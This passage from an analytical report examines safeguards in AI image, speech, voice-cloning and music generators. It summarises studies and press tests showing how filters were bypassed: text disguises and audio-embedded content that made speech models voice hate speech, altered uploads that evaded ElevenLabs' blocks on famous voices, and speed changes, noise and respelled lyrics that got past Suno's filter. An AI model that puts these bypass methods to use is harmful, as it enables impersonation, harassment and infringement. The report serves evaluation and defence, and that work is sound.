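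That figure is far below the 27% to 40% that Li and colleagues reported for GPT-image-2, which appears to be from the same generation of OpenAI's technology. The two numbers measure different things. Li and colleagues used requests designed to get past filters, counted the best of four attempts and judged the results with general detectors of unsafe images. OpenAI used its own prompts, counted each image separately and judged the images against its own policies.

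OpenAI reports results for the later ChatGPT Images 2.5 by subject. On prompts for sexual images, the main model produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time. The checks blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% would have reached the user. For hateful images, the model produced a safe picture 87.7% of the time, leaving far fewer for the checks to block. Protection against sexual images of a real person depends mainly on the checks, so an altered request that got past them would have serious effects. Where the share of unsafe pictures shown to users was lower than in the previous version, the difference was not statistically significant.

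### Uploaded photographs of real people

Uploaded photographs are the closest image counterpart to the voice samples used in cloning. When OpenAI launched image generation in 2025, it did not let users edit realistic photographs of children. Users could edit photographs of adults, but OpenAI sought to block edits that were sexual, violent or hateful, or that gave instructions for illegal activities.

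OpenAI applied the same restrictions to adult public figures, whom users could depict from a written description alone. Public figures could opt out. OpenAI had previously tried to stop its older DALL·E models from producing any picture of a public figure, which also ruled out satire and educational uses. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by OpenAI's head of model behaviour, describes the new policy as a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. One drawback of the narrower policy is that it requires judgement about context. OpenAI concedes that a picture may be bullying in a way that only the intended victim would recognise.

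To enforce the rule on children, a classifier labeled every uploaded image as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. OpenAI tested it on nearly 4,000 images and reported its recall (the share of images of a given type that it found) and its precision (the share of its labels that were right).

| Group | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic person of any age | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
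| Realistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Realistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

The classifier missed about 33 of the 1,113 images of children. It applied the label "child" about 1,350 times, and around 270 of those labels were wrong. It also failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as adults. OpenAI deliberately tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, and acknowledged that it may flag adults who look young. This protects nearly all children but prevents a fair number of adults from editing their own pictures.

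The classifier estimates age and does not identify anyone, so a user who uploads a photograph of a colleague gets the same treatment as one who uploads a self-portrait. The system card describes no step in which the person in the picture gives consent. It also reports no test with photographs altered to mislead the classifier, so its figures, which come from a fixed set of images, don't show how well the check works on altered ones.

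In a later system card, OpenAI warns that the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could make deepfakes more convincing. In its adversarial tests, 1.64% of outcomes were unsafe images shown to the user in a category that includes compromising depictions of real people. The category also covers religious satire and other subjects, so there is no separate rate for real people or for uploaded photographs.

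### Text-to-speech systems and harmful words

A text-to-speech system is supposed to say exactly what the user types, so many chatbot jailbreaks are useless against it, as *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. These jailbreaks often surround a request with a fictional scenario or strings of odd characters, and a speech system would read all of that aloud. Attacks that alter an input recording also don't apply when the input is text. A speech system may still have weaknesses of its own.

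Chen and colleagues studied the danger in the words spoken, leaving aside whose voice speaks them. Their sentences contained hate, harassment, violence and references to illegal acts. They took 413 in English from comments on YouTube and Reddit, 881 in Chinese from social media, and wrote 62 more themselves. They sent each sentence ten times. With no attack beyond a plain instruction to read the text aloud, the English comments and the Chinese sentences gave these results:

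| System | English: attempts refused | English: sentences refused all ten times | Chinese: sentences refused all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0% | 80.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 42.8% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9% | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| Google's conventional text-to-speech | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IndexTTS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two systems are conventional speech models with no guardrails, so they refused nothing and no jailbreak was needed. The other three are built on audio-language models, which have had some safety training, but their protection was uneven. GPT-4o-mini-tts is a specialised version of GPT-4o-mini-audio, yet it refused far less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra training for speech may have weakened the original safeguards. GPT-4o-mini-tts refused 42.8% of attempts on the English comments, but when each sentence was tried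 ten times, 86.4% of them got through at least once.

Chen and colleagues then tried five attacks on the systems built on language models, adding Google's Gemini 2.5 Live and a small GPT-5 model connected to a separate speech synthesiser. Two attacks disguised the meaning of the text, and the other three moved part of the content from the text into an audio clip. These attacks are more elaborate than the small changes in the Best-of-N study, and a person would not always recognise the disguised sentence.

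To make the test harder, they kept only sentences that a system had refused in all ten plain attempts. They report that, for each of the five systems, at least one attack eventually got the system to speak every remaining hate-speech sentence. Single attempts succeeded less often. With the English comments, GPT-4o-mini-audio refused 75.5% of attempts using one of the text disguises, 35.2% using one of the audio attacks, and 13.6% using the two together. Across systems, the text disguises were generally more effective, but they made the speech sound less natural.

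This is good evidence that the same kinds of changes work on several speech systems, although Gemini could not interpret the three audio attacks. It is weaker evidence that a single altered request would work everywhere, because one of the attacks used trial and error to find a version that worked on each system. The study is also the best evidence so far that image and speech generators share a weakness. A check can examine one form of a request while the forbidden meaning reaches the generator, or the listener, in another.

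The systems in the experiment spoke in preset voices, not cloned ones, and switching among four of these voices made only a minor difference. A cloned voice would add a second harm, impersonation, which none of these measurements covers.

### Defences against harmful speech

Chen and colleagues tested three defences. The first was a leading detector of synthetic speech, which a website might use to find generated audio after someone posts it. It recognised at most 25% of the recordings from GPT-4o-mini-audio. Its equal error rate against 10,000 human recordings was over 75%, which is worse than guessing, so it tended to rate the synthetic speech as more genuine than the human speech. It recognised up to 70% of the recordings from the small GPT-5 model with its separate synthesiser, probably because that speech was of lower quality.

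A website could transcribe posted audio and run an ordinary text filter on the transcript. This method flagged at least 66% of the harmful recordings from each attack. But an attacker can alter a recording before posting it. Chen and colleagues added faint noise that made the transcription software write down the wrong words, although human listeners still heard the original sentence. Detection then fell sharply.

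The third defence checks the model's answer before the user receives anything. Many audio-language models produce a text version of their answer along with the speech, so the provider can check that text without a transcription step. This caught between 57% and 93% of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini-audio. The 93% figure assumes that the provider can undo one of the disguises, and without that the check would catch 72% of those attacks. Some attacks are spread over several requests, so the provider would also have to store a user's recent outputs and examine them together, which makes the check slower to respond.

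These results come from the 62 sentences that Chen and colleagues wrote, all of them harmful, so they don't measure how often legitimate text would be blocked. A text filter might well stop a novelist's dialogue or a documentary that quotes a racist speech. Chen and colleagues also propose including their attacks in safety training, but they did not test this. Conventional systems such as Google's could adopt a simpler version of the provider's check by filtering the text they receive. Even if attackers learned to get round the filter, it would be better than refusing nothing.

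### Music generators

A song adds melody and style to words and may spread further than a spoken message. In *Please (Don't) Stop the Music*, a talk at a USENIX security conference in August, Kirschner (2025) examined the two main providers of AI music. Kirschner, a security researcher at the games company Niantic, argues that extremist groups use harmful music for propaganda, recruitment and income, and that others can use it for targeted harassment. Generators make such songs much quicker and easier to produce.

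He reports getting past the providers' safety filters and proposes a more reliable classifier to block harmful music. His summary of the talk supports the claim that music services share the general weakness of filtered generators, but it gives no success rates for the bypasses and no evidence on whether an altered request for one service would work on the other. The classifier is a reasonable direction given the results for images and speech, but its value depends on how many harmful songs it misses and how many legitimate ones it blocks, and the summary gives neither figure. A crude filter would reject material used in protest songs, horror soundtracks and satire.

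A better classifier of harmful content would still pass a cheerful love song in a famous singer's voice, because the lyrics break no rules and the only problem is whose voice it uses. To stop such a song, a service needs a separate check that recognises people.

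## How ElevenLabs and others block the voices of real people

After a political scandal, ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech and voice cloning, introduced a check that recognises particular people. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated phone call that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell them not to vote. The person behind the calls later faced a $6 million fine from the Federal Communications Commission, according to letters by Senator Maggie Hassan that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published.

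### The robocall and the no-go voices

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, traced the clone. Its researchers removed the noise and silence from a recording of the call, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems. They concluded that the speech almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports, citing an unnamed source, that ElevenLabs then suspended the account of the user who made it.

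ElevenLabs already had a public tool for recognising its own speech, but it did badly on this call. Bloomberg News ran a recording of the call through the tool and got a 2% chance that the speech was synthetic or from ElevenLabs. Pindrop's cleaned copy got an 84% match. ElevenLabs has claimed 99% precision and 80% recall for the tool, but only on unmodified samples, and a phone line modifies all the audio it carries. Even a perfect tool of this kind would have identified the call only after voters had heard it, so to prevent a clone, a service has to recognise the voice before it generates the speech.

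At the time of the call, ElevenLabs let users clone public figures if the result was obviously a parody. It changed its policy on impersonating public figures in February 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. It also introduced "no-go voices", a set of high-risk voices that its software tries to detect and block. In *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*, 404 Media soon reported that it could still clone the voices of Biden and the singer Taylor Swift by altering the upload without changing its pitch or speed. A press test like this shows that a block can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

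### A test with eight politicians

The first systematic figures came a few months later from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). The Center, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested six popular cloning tools on the voices of eight politicians from the United States, Britain and the European Union. For each politician, its researchers took about two minutes of speech from a public video. They used each tool to try to generate five false statements in every voice, including a bomb warning and a confession of election fraud, for a total of 40 tests per tool and 240 in all. A test counted as a safety failure if it produced a convincing clip that at least two researchers agreed could mislead people.

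| Tool | Convincing clips | Blocked | Unconvincing clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 193 (80%) | 25 (10%) | 22 (9%) |

All 25 blocks came from ElevenLabs, which refused to clone the voices of Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer for any of the five statements tested with each. It cloned Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton. Five people out of eight is therefore a more accurate measure of the block than 25 tests out of 40. The three EU politicians probably weren't among the no-go voices. The researchers used clear, unaltered recordings, so the test is good evidence of whom ElevenLabs had chosen to protect but very weak evidence of how well its software recognises a disguised voice.

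The other five tools produced convincing clips in 179 of 200 tests, and the other 21 clips failed only because they sounded wrong. Three of these tools (Descript, Invideo AI and Veed) required a recording of a specific statement, which the researchers could not find in a politician's public speeches. The researchers used a different cloning tool to produce the statement, and 99 of the 120 tests still gave convincing clips. Speechify and PlayHT, which had no such requirement, gave convincing clips in all 80 tests. The requirement did not block any of the tests, but it may have reduced the quality of some clones, since those tools were working partly from synthetic speech.

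How well one company's safeguards work thus depends partly on its competitors' safeguards. Callum Hood, the Center's head of research, made this point in Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024), and ElevenLabs said it hoped other companies would introduce similar features.

Written rules made little difference. Speechify prohibited deceptive cloning without consent and PlayHT had no rule, yet both failed every test. Invideo AI refused the bomb warning for two of the politicians but accepted the identical request on a second attempt, so the Center did not count this as a block. The same variation between attempts made repetition effective in the Best-of-N study.

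### Consent and ordinary people

A list of blocked famous voices doesn't protect people who aren't famous, and a criminal who wants money from a family has more reason to imitate a grandson than a president. Hassan's letters describe a man who went to prison for his part in a scheme that took around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims say the callers used AI to imitate their relatives. No company could list everyone's relatives, so to protect them it has to ask whether the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned.

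In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), the American product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports found that four of the six companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. To clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, the investigators only had to tick a box confirming that they had the right to do so, or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

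ElevenLabs had the best result in the test with politicians but was among the weakest in this one. The findings are compatible because ElevenLabs had reason to guard the politicians' voices but no reason to know the voice used in the second study. According to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*, ElevenLabs replied that it also screens customers, verifies some voices, and blocks hundreds of public figures with its no-go technology. Even a list of hundreds covers only a tiny share of the people whom someone might want to clone.

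The other two companies asked for more than a declaration. Resemble AI required the speaker to record in real time, but Consumer Reports got round this by playing a recording, according to NBC Miami. Descript required a recording of a consent statement. NBC Miami describes that safeguard as somewhat effective because the statement is hard to fake without another cloning service, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate had used one to fake it ten months earlier.

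Consumer Reports does not want to ban voice cloning. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's (2025) testimony to a Senate subcommittee on the organisation's behalf, lists faster audio editing, film dubbing and automatic narration among the technology's legitimate uses. The organisation asks companies for a technical means of confirming the speaker's consent, and also counts collecting identifying information about customers among the basic precautions. That information doesn't prevent cloning, but it makes the person who ordered a clone easier to find.

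### What the companies require in 2026

According to its *Safety* page, ElevenLabs blocks the cloning of celebrity and other high-risk voices, and requires "technological verification" for Professional Voice Cloning, its high-fidelity tool. It earlier described this verification as a "voiceCAPTCHA" that ensures users can clone only their own voice. It has not described an equivalent check for its quicker cloning tool, but has said that users of any cloning tool must verify their accounts with billing details. Classifiers and human reviewers also monitor what users make.

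Under ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, trying to break the policy is also a violation, even if the attempt fails. Anyone who believes a user has cloned their voice without consent can report it, and users can appeal penalties. ElevenLabs admits that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones.

In April 2026, Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs what percentage of attempts to clone no-go voices it stops in real time. She also asked how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it had detected before the clone was made, and how many only afterwards. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) quotes a reply in which the company lists its safeguards but gives no success rate. LOVO, Speechify and VEED, which received similar letters, did not immediately respond to Axios. Hassan did not accuse any of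 the four companies of wrongdoing in the letters.

A company might struggle to answer Hassan even if it wanted to, because its records contain only the attempts it stopped and the failures it later discovered. A success rate based on these records would be too high because it would leave out undiscovered failures. A test would give a more reliable figure if someone uploaded known voices, some of them altered, and counted how many the system recognised.

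The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (July 2026) alleges that Speechify shows users a script to read aloud but does not verify that the recording contains it, so consent depends on a ticked box. Law students prepared the complaint for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, citing consumer protection law and state laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The testers say they cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and had a clone of Biden's voice repeat the message of the 2024 robocall. These are an advocacy group's allegations, and no court or regulator has ruled on them. If they are accurate, the script step that Speechify has added since the earlier tests provides very little protection.

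### How software compares two voices

ElevenLabs does not explain on its safety pages how it recognises a no-go voice. The standard method uses speaker embeddings and has four steps.

First, the service collects recordings of each person it wants to protect. A neural network turns each recording into an embedding, which is typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers have trained the network on many speakers so that recordings of the same person get similar embeddings and recordings of different people get different ones. The service can average several embeddings of the same person to reduce the effect of a bad microphone or a head cold in any one recording.

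Second, the same network computes an embedding for the user's upload. Third, the software measures how close the upload is to each protected voice. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The software computes the top half by multiplying each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adding the products. The bottom half is the length of a times the length of b, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

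In a toy example with two numbers per voice, the protected singer is (3, 4) and an upload of the same singer is (4, 3). The numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the score is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A stranger at (4, −3) scores 0 because the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0.

Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold and blocks the upload if the score is higher. With a threshold of 0.7, it would block the singer and accept the stranger. If someone changes the singer's recording so that its embedding moves to (5, 0), the score falls to 15/25 = 0.6 and the recording passes. The service could lower the threshold to 0.55 to catch it, but then it would also block every stranger who scores 0.6.

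The check can make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when it accepts a protected voice, and a false match occurs when it blocks a voice that isn't protected. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false matches, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better network or better recordings.

### Rare voices among many uploads

Most blocks can be mistakes even when both error rates look small. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 500 contain a protected voice. Its check catches 90% of the protected voices and wrongly matches 0.1% of the other uploads, so it correctly blocks 450 uploads and wrongly blocks about 1,000.

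It then blocks 450 of the 500 protected voices and misses 50. It also wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other 999,500 uploads, or about 1,000. Only 31% of the roughly 1,450 blocks are correct, and the rest affect users who have done nothing wrong. This happens because innocent uploads outnumber protected ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many errors.

Suppose that the service raises its threshold, and that this cuts false matches to 0.01% and the share of protected voices caught to 70%.

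| Setting | Protected voices blocked | Protected voices missed | Innocent uploads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 450 | 50 | about 1,000 |
| Higher threshold | 350 | 150 | about 100 |

Now 78% of the blocks are correct, but three times as many protected voices get through. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed clone does compared with wrongly blocking a customer. The first setting seems clearly better for a president's voice in the week before an election, but it may not be for a minor celebrity whom people mostly clone for jokes.

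Adding names to the list makes false matches more common. If the list has 500 voices, an overall false-match rate of 0.1% means that a stranger has about a one in 500,000 chance of matching any particular voice. With 5,000 voices and the same threshold, the overall rate would rise to about 1%, and the service would wrongly block about 10,000 uploads. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors but protect the original 500 people less well. A company may therefore leave European politicians off its list to limit false matches rather than out of neglect, though adding three more names would barely have increased them.

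Repeated attempts also make these checks less effective. If a check misses 10% of protected voices, and each new recording of the same person were an independent trial, someone who tried ten recordings would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). Real trials are not independent, because some voices are easier to recognise than others and a service can react to early failures. A rule against failed attempts helps if the service suspends the account before the tenth upload. The service must also avoid suspending honest customers whose voices resemble a celebrity's, because they will fail repeatedly too.

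A service could ask the 1,450 flagged users for further proof, such as reading a sentence aloud, instead of rejecting every upload that matches. Most of the 1,000 innocent users would be delayed by a minute and could then continue. This makes a low threshold much more practical.

### Voices with a changed pitch or speed

The example assumed a constant miss rate, but altering the recording raises it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, pitch scaling raised the equal error rate to an average of 39%.

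That figure cannot directly replace the 10% miss rate in the example. An equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the two errors balance, and altered voices need a different threshold from normal ones. A working service has already set its threshold, probably on normal speech. When altered recordings score lower, the service will tend to miss more than 39% of them, but its false matches among ordinary customers will stay the same and its daily statistics would look normal.

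One remedy is to add copies of each recording to the training data at different pitches and speeds, with every copy labelled as the original speaker. The network then learns to give less weight to features that change with playback speed and more to those that don't. Labelling the copies as new speakers, as some engineers do, could have the opposite effect.

This training could also increase false matches. Pitch and formants help to distinguish one person from another, so a network that gives them less weight may confuse two people who differ mainly in how deep their voices are. The training also helps mainly with alterations that the engineers anticipated. If the change that defeated ElevenLabs' block in 404 Media's test was not one of pitch or speed, this training might not have helped.

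A service could instead keep the network unchanged and store altered versions of each protected voice. With five versions of each of 500 people's voices, it would make 2,500 comparisons per upload. False matches would rise less than fivefold, because a stranger who sounds like one version of a voice will often sound like the next version too. Stored versions are easier to update than a network, and the service could reserve them for the few people whose clones would do the most harm.

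### A list, a live reading or a check on the output

A list of forbidden voices is appealing because most users don't have to do anything, but it protects only the people on it. It is also the easiest design to defeat by altering a recording, because any change that makes the voice different enough from the protected one will work.

Suno requires proof of consent by live reading for its voice feature. The user reads a sentence aloud, and the service compares the upload with that reading. This can protect the relatives whom scammers imitate as well as politicians. It also makes altering an upload less useful, because a singer's altered voice has to resemble the user's, not just differ from the original.

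A live reading is useful only if it establishes that the speaker said the right words, that the voice matches the upload, and that a person is speaking at that moment. In the reported failures, Speechify allegedly did not verify the words, Resemble AI accepted a recording in place of a live speaker, and Descript, Invideo AI and Veed accepted a synthetic voice. That voice presumably passed any comparison with the politician's because it was a clone. Changing the sentence every time defeats old recordings but not a cloning tool that can say anything, so the service also needs to detect synthetic speech. The ElevenLabs tool's result on the robocall suggests that detection can become unreliable once the sound has passed through another device.

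Live reading also excludes some people with good reasons to clone a voice. ElevenLabs promotes its technology as a way to restore the voices of people who can no longer speak because of illness or an accident. These people may have years of old recordings but no way to read a new sentence aloud. A family with a dead relative's recordings has the same problem, as does a studio that has a signed contract when the actor isn't present. A company can check documents instead, but this takes staff and time, and people could use forged documents to pass the check.

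Mistakes at least cause less trouble than with a list. The software compares an upload with one person's voice instead of hundreds, and an honest user it wrongly rejects can usually try again.

The third design checks the generated speech, as the classifier for GPT-4o's preset voices does. OpenAI tested that classifier on speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and samples of various human voices.

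| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The classifier caught every wrong voice in the test, but 4% of its alarms in English were false and interrupted conversations unnecessarily. OpenAI concedes that the classifier may cut off more conversations than necessary in other languages.

The precision would probably be lower in daily use, for the same reason that most blocks in the invented example were wrong. Suppose that half of the test clips had a wrong voice. In every 200 clips, the classifier would then have caught all 100 wrong voices and raised about four false alarms on the 100 correct ones. If the model used a wrong voice in only one of every 1,000 real conversations, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 42 mistaken interruptions for each correct one. OpenAI does not report what share of its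 test clips had a wrong voice, so this calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the true rate. The recall of 1.0 does not depend on that share, but it also comes from a fixed set of samples that OpenAI chose.

A cloning service cannot copy this design directly, because its output is supposed to match the upload, so a faithful clone of a stolen voice would pass. The service would have to compare the output with the voices of a list of protected people, and anyone not on the list would still be unprotected.

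Checking the output against a list of protected voices can still catch some clones that upload screening missed. If the generator makes a distorted voice sound more natural, the result may resemble the protected person more than the upload did. But if it reproduces the change in pitch along with the voice, the output check will miss the clone too.

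## Speed changes and Suno's upload filter

ElevenLabs' no-go system is designed to recognise certain people's voices in any recording. Suno, the music generator, instead checks uploaded songs against known recordings. Such a filter can recognise Beyoncé's "Freedom" without storing any description of her voice, so if it fails to match the song, it cannot identify the singer.

### Uploads, covers and voice models

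Suno users can start a song from almost any sound, including a phone recording, a jam session or their own finished production, according to Suno's *Ensuring Content Integrity*. The Covers feature makes a new version of an uploaded track. Suno (2024) announced that Audible Magic, a company that identifies music for online platforms, would screen these files as users uploaded them. Audible Magic says the aim is to block copyrighted recordings. Stable Audio 2.0 also uses Audible Magic, according to Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works*.

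In September 2025, Suno added Suno Studio, an audio workstation for subscribers to its most expensive plan, Premier. Subscribers can edit an uploaded track there and generate a cover from it.

Voices, which lets users sing through Suno in their own voice, relies instead on comparing the singing with a phrase the user speaks. Shulman (2026), Suno's co-founder and chief executive, adds in *Suno v5.5* that the phrase is random and that only the person who made a voice model can use it.

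Suno's terms of 5 May 2026 also forbade users from making a voice model of another person, or uploading anyone else's voice while making their own, according to ConductAtlas' *Voice Model Must Be Own Voice Only* (2026). This is stricter than Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2026), which forbid using a real person's voice without permission. Under the May terms, a producer could not model a bandmate's voice even with the bandmate's permission. Suno introduced new terms in September, and the clause may have changed.

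Suno describes no such voice comparison for covers. Its *Safety Center* mentions checks for similarity to existing recordings and lyrics, but none of the singer's identity. Someone who could not make a voice model of Ozzy Osbourne might therefore still get an imitation of him by covering a Black Sabbath song.

### The Verge's test

In April, O'Brien (2026) reported a test of the filter in *Suno is a music copyright nightmare*, an article for the technology news site The Verge. He found that Suno would probably reject a well-known hit in its original form but often accepted it after a large change of speed. Adding noise seemed to make acceptance almost certain. He obtained covers of "Freedom", Black Sabbath's "Paranoid", Aqua's "Barbie Girl", the Dead Kennedys' "California Über Alles" and Pink Floyd's "Another Brick in the Wall".

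Changing the speed did not have to spoil the cover, because the change is largely reversible. The generator could work from audio much closer to the original than the file the filter had checked. Image generators have a similar weakness when a prompt filter misses a meaning that the generator recovers.

Suno versions 4.5 and 4.5+ reproduced the original instrumental arrangement with very small changes to the sound. Version 5 departed further from the originals, adding guitar and piano to "Freedom" and turning "California Über Alles" into a fiddle tune. O'Brien does not mention version 5.5, which Suno had released in late March.

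Suno checks lyrics separately. When O'Brien pasted in the official words of a song, the service flagged them and produced gibberish vocals. It accepted the words of "Freedom" after small spelling changes, and accepted part of the song unchanged. The respelled words sound almost the same when sung.

O'Brien described the generated voices as slightly inaccurate versions of Osbourne and Beyoncé, the singers on the original recordings. He found the imitation of Osbourne alarmingly accurate but lacking in nuance and dynamics. He expected most people to notice the difference between the covers and the originals, although a casual listener might mistake some covers for alternate takes.

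The filter accepted some lesser-known recordings without alteration, including tracks by the singer-songwriter Matt Wilson, the musician Charles Bissell and the experimental artist Claire Rousay, as well as one of O'Brien's own songs. O'Brien had the right to upload his song, but the filter had no information about who he was, so a stranger could presumably have uploaded the same file.

Suno also appeared to scan tracks only when users uploaded them. O'Brien saw no sign that it checked the generated songs for infringement or rescanned them before export. A user could then send a cover to a streaming service through a distributor and earn money from it. Streaming services have their own checks, and Spotify told The Verge that it looks for duplicate or highly similar tracks and has people review the results. O'Brien thinks independent musicians are the most vulnerable. He describes a folk singer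 who found apparent AI covers of her songs on her Spotify profile, though it is unclear which system made them.

### What the test establishes

The test is good evidence that Suno's filter could fail on famous songs and that the resulting covers could be recognisable. It does not provide a success rate, because O'Brien doesn't say how many attempts he made or list any songs that the filter continued to block. Even if all five songs he named had passed on the first attempt, a wide range of rates would be possible. A method that worked on 55% of songs would still succeed on five in a row about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). He also chose the songs himself, and writers tend to describe the examples that worked.

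*Suno*, a report by the German technology site Heise, repeats these findings and adds no trials of its own, so it is not independent confirmation.

The test also can't show whether pitch or tempo caused the failures, because O'Brien does not report changing one without the other. He added noise only alongside another change. His results therefore support a claim about large speed changes, with or without noise, but are only indirect evidence about pitch.

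A large speed change is also a doubtful example of a perturbation. Most people would probably still recognize the tune, but the singer might sound like someone else. Since Suno's filter checked for the recording, whether people can recognize the tune matters more here than whether they can recognize the voice.

Suno's filter may have failed because it used only Audible Magic's standard identification system. Audible Magic's chief scientist, Erling Wold, writes that this system easily handles changes in pitch and timing of a few percent, and that customers use a separate service, Broad Spectrum, for larger ones. A 3% increase in playback speed raises the pitch by about half a semitone (12 · log₂(1.03) ≈ 0.51), whereas a 20% increase raises it by about three semitones. O'Brien's changes were far beyond a few percent. But neither company says which service Suno had, and Broad Spectrum or the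 way Suno configured it could also have failed.

Altered music is too common for a platform to treat every changed recording as an attempt to cheat. Wold reports that as much as half the music on platforms for user-made content has a changed pitch or tempo, and that a significant number of tracks differ from the original by 20% or more. Among the larger changes, speeding up is about four times as common as slowing down. These are a vendor's own figures, from an advertisement for its product, but people do make fast versions for TikTok, and some musicians shift a song by a semitone so they can play along without retuning.

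Screening also inconveniences legitimate users. Jack Righteous, a blog for people who make music with AI, has advice for users who are told that their own audio matches an existing work. The cause might be a sample, a loop, a song the user has already released or a false match. A recording can match perfectly and still belong to the uploader, so a more sensitive recogniser would not solve this problem without some way of proving ownership.

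### Where the singer's voice comes from

In O'Brien's test, Suno may have cloned Beyoncé's voice from the altered upload, but the cover could have come to sound like her in other ways. The model had probably already learned from a lot of popular singing, and the lyrics could also have helped it produce a familiar performance.

Suno can apparently imitate a singer's voice from its training alone. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno is a music AI company*, Ed Newton-Rex reports that, without his uploading a recording, version 3 seemed to generate vocals like Eminem's from a text prompt with a slightly altered artist's name. Later evidence about the training data makes this plausible. According to MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries*, hacked source code from 2023 and 2024 suggests that Suno trained its vocal models on a cappella versions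 of songs from YouTube. Isolated singing would be especially useful for learning what a voice sounds like, although the data does not show whether any particular singer was included.

Record labels also say they could repeatedly reproduce versions of very famous songs, according to 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued*. They made this claim in a lawsuit about training, so it is little evidence of how much uploading audio contributes to the copying.

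The lyrics probably have a weaker influence, at least on the music. Complete Music Update's *Suno AI's faulty guardrails* reports that Suno reproduced the words of well-known songs such as "American Pie", often over music that didn't resemble the original. The report covers only the words and the music, so it doesn't show whether familiar lyrics make the model imitate the original singer.

| Evidence | Uploaded song | Known lyrics | Reported result |
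|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien's covers | Yes | Yes, with small changes | Music and voice close to the original |
| Newton-Rex's test of version 3 | No | None supplied | Vocals that seemed to resemble Eminem's |
| Complete Music Update's examples | None reported | Yes, produced by Suno | Often unrelated music, with no finding on the voice |

An upload with completely new lyrics would be a more informative comparison. If the output still had the singer's voice, the lyrics could not be the cause, but the model might have learned the voice in training. Using recordings by unknown singers would help rule out that explanation, because the model is less likely to have learned their voices. O'Brien's lesser-known recordings might have served this purpose, but he reports only that they passed the filter, not whether the new vocals resembled the original singers.

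A controlled experiment would need at least four conditions for each singer: the upload with its original lyrics, the upload with new lyrics, the original lyrics without an upload, and neither. Researchers could then use speaker embeddings to compare each generated voice with the real one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the similarity scores were 0.65, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.30 in that order. The upload would then have raised similarity by 0.30 with either set of lyrics, and the original lyrics would have raised it by only 0.05. Training would not explain all of the 0.30 in the last condition, because two strangers who sing in the same style may also score above zero.

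Measuring the effect of the alteration would require testing unaltered recordings too, and changing pitch and tempo separately. The published accounts of Suno's filter contain no such experiment. Zheng and colleagues measured how pitch scaling hides a speaker from an automatic check, but they did not feed the altered speech to a cloning model. O'Brien generated new vocals but judged the resemblance by ear. The claim that an altered recording can lead to voice cloning therefore combines two results that none of these studies measured together.

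Even so, The Verge's test points to a weakness in Suno's consent system. A cover can imitate a singer without the singer's consent, whether the resemblance comes from the upload, from training or from both. The spoken phrase protects people from having others make voice models of them, but Suno reports no comparable protection for singers whose songs are covered.

### Suno's response and its 2026 safeguards

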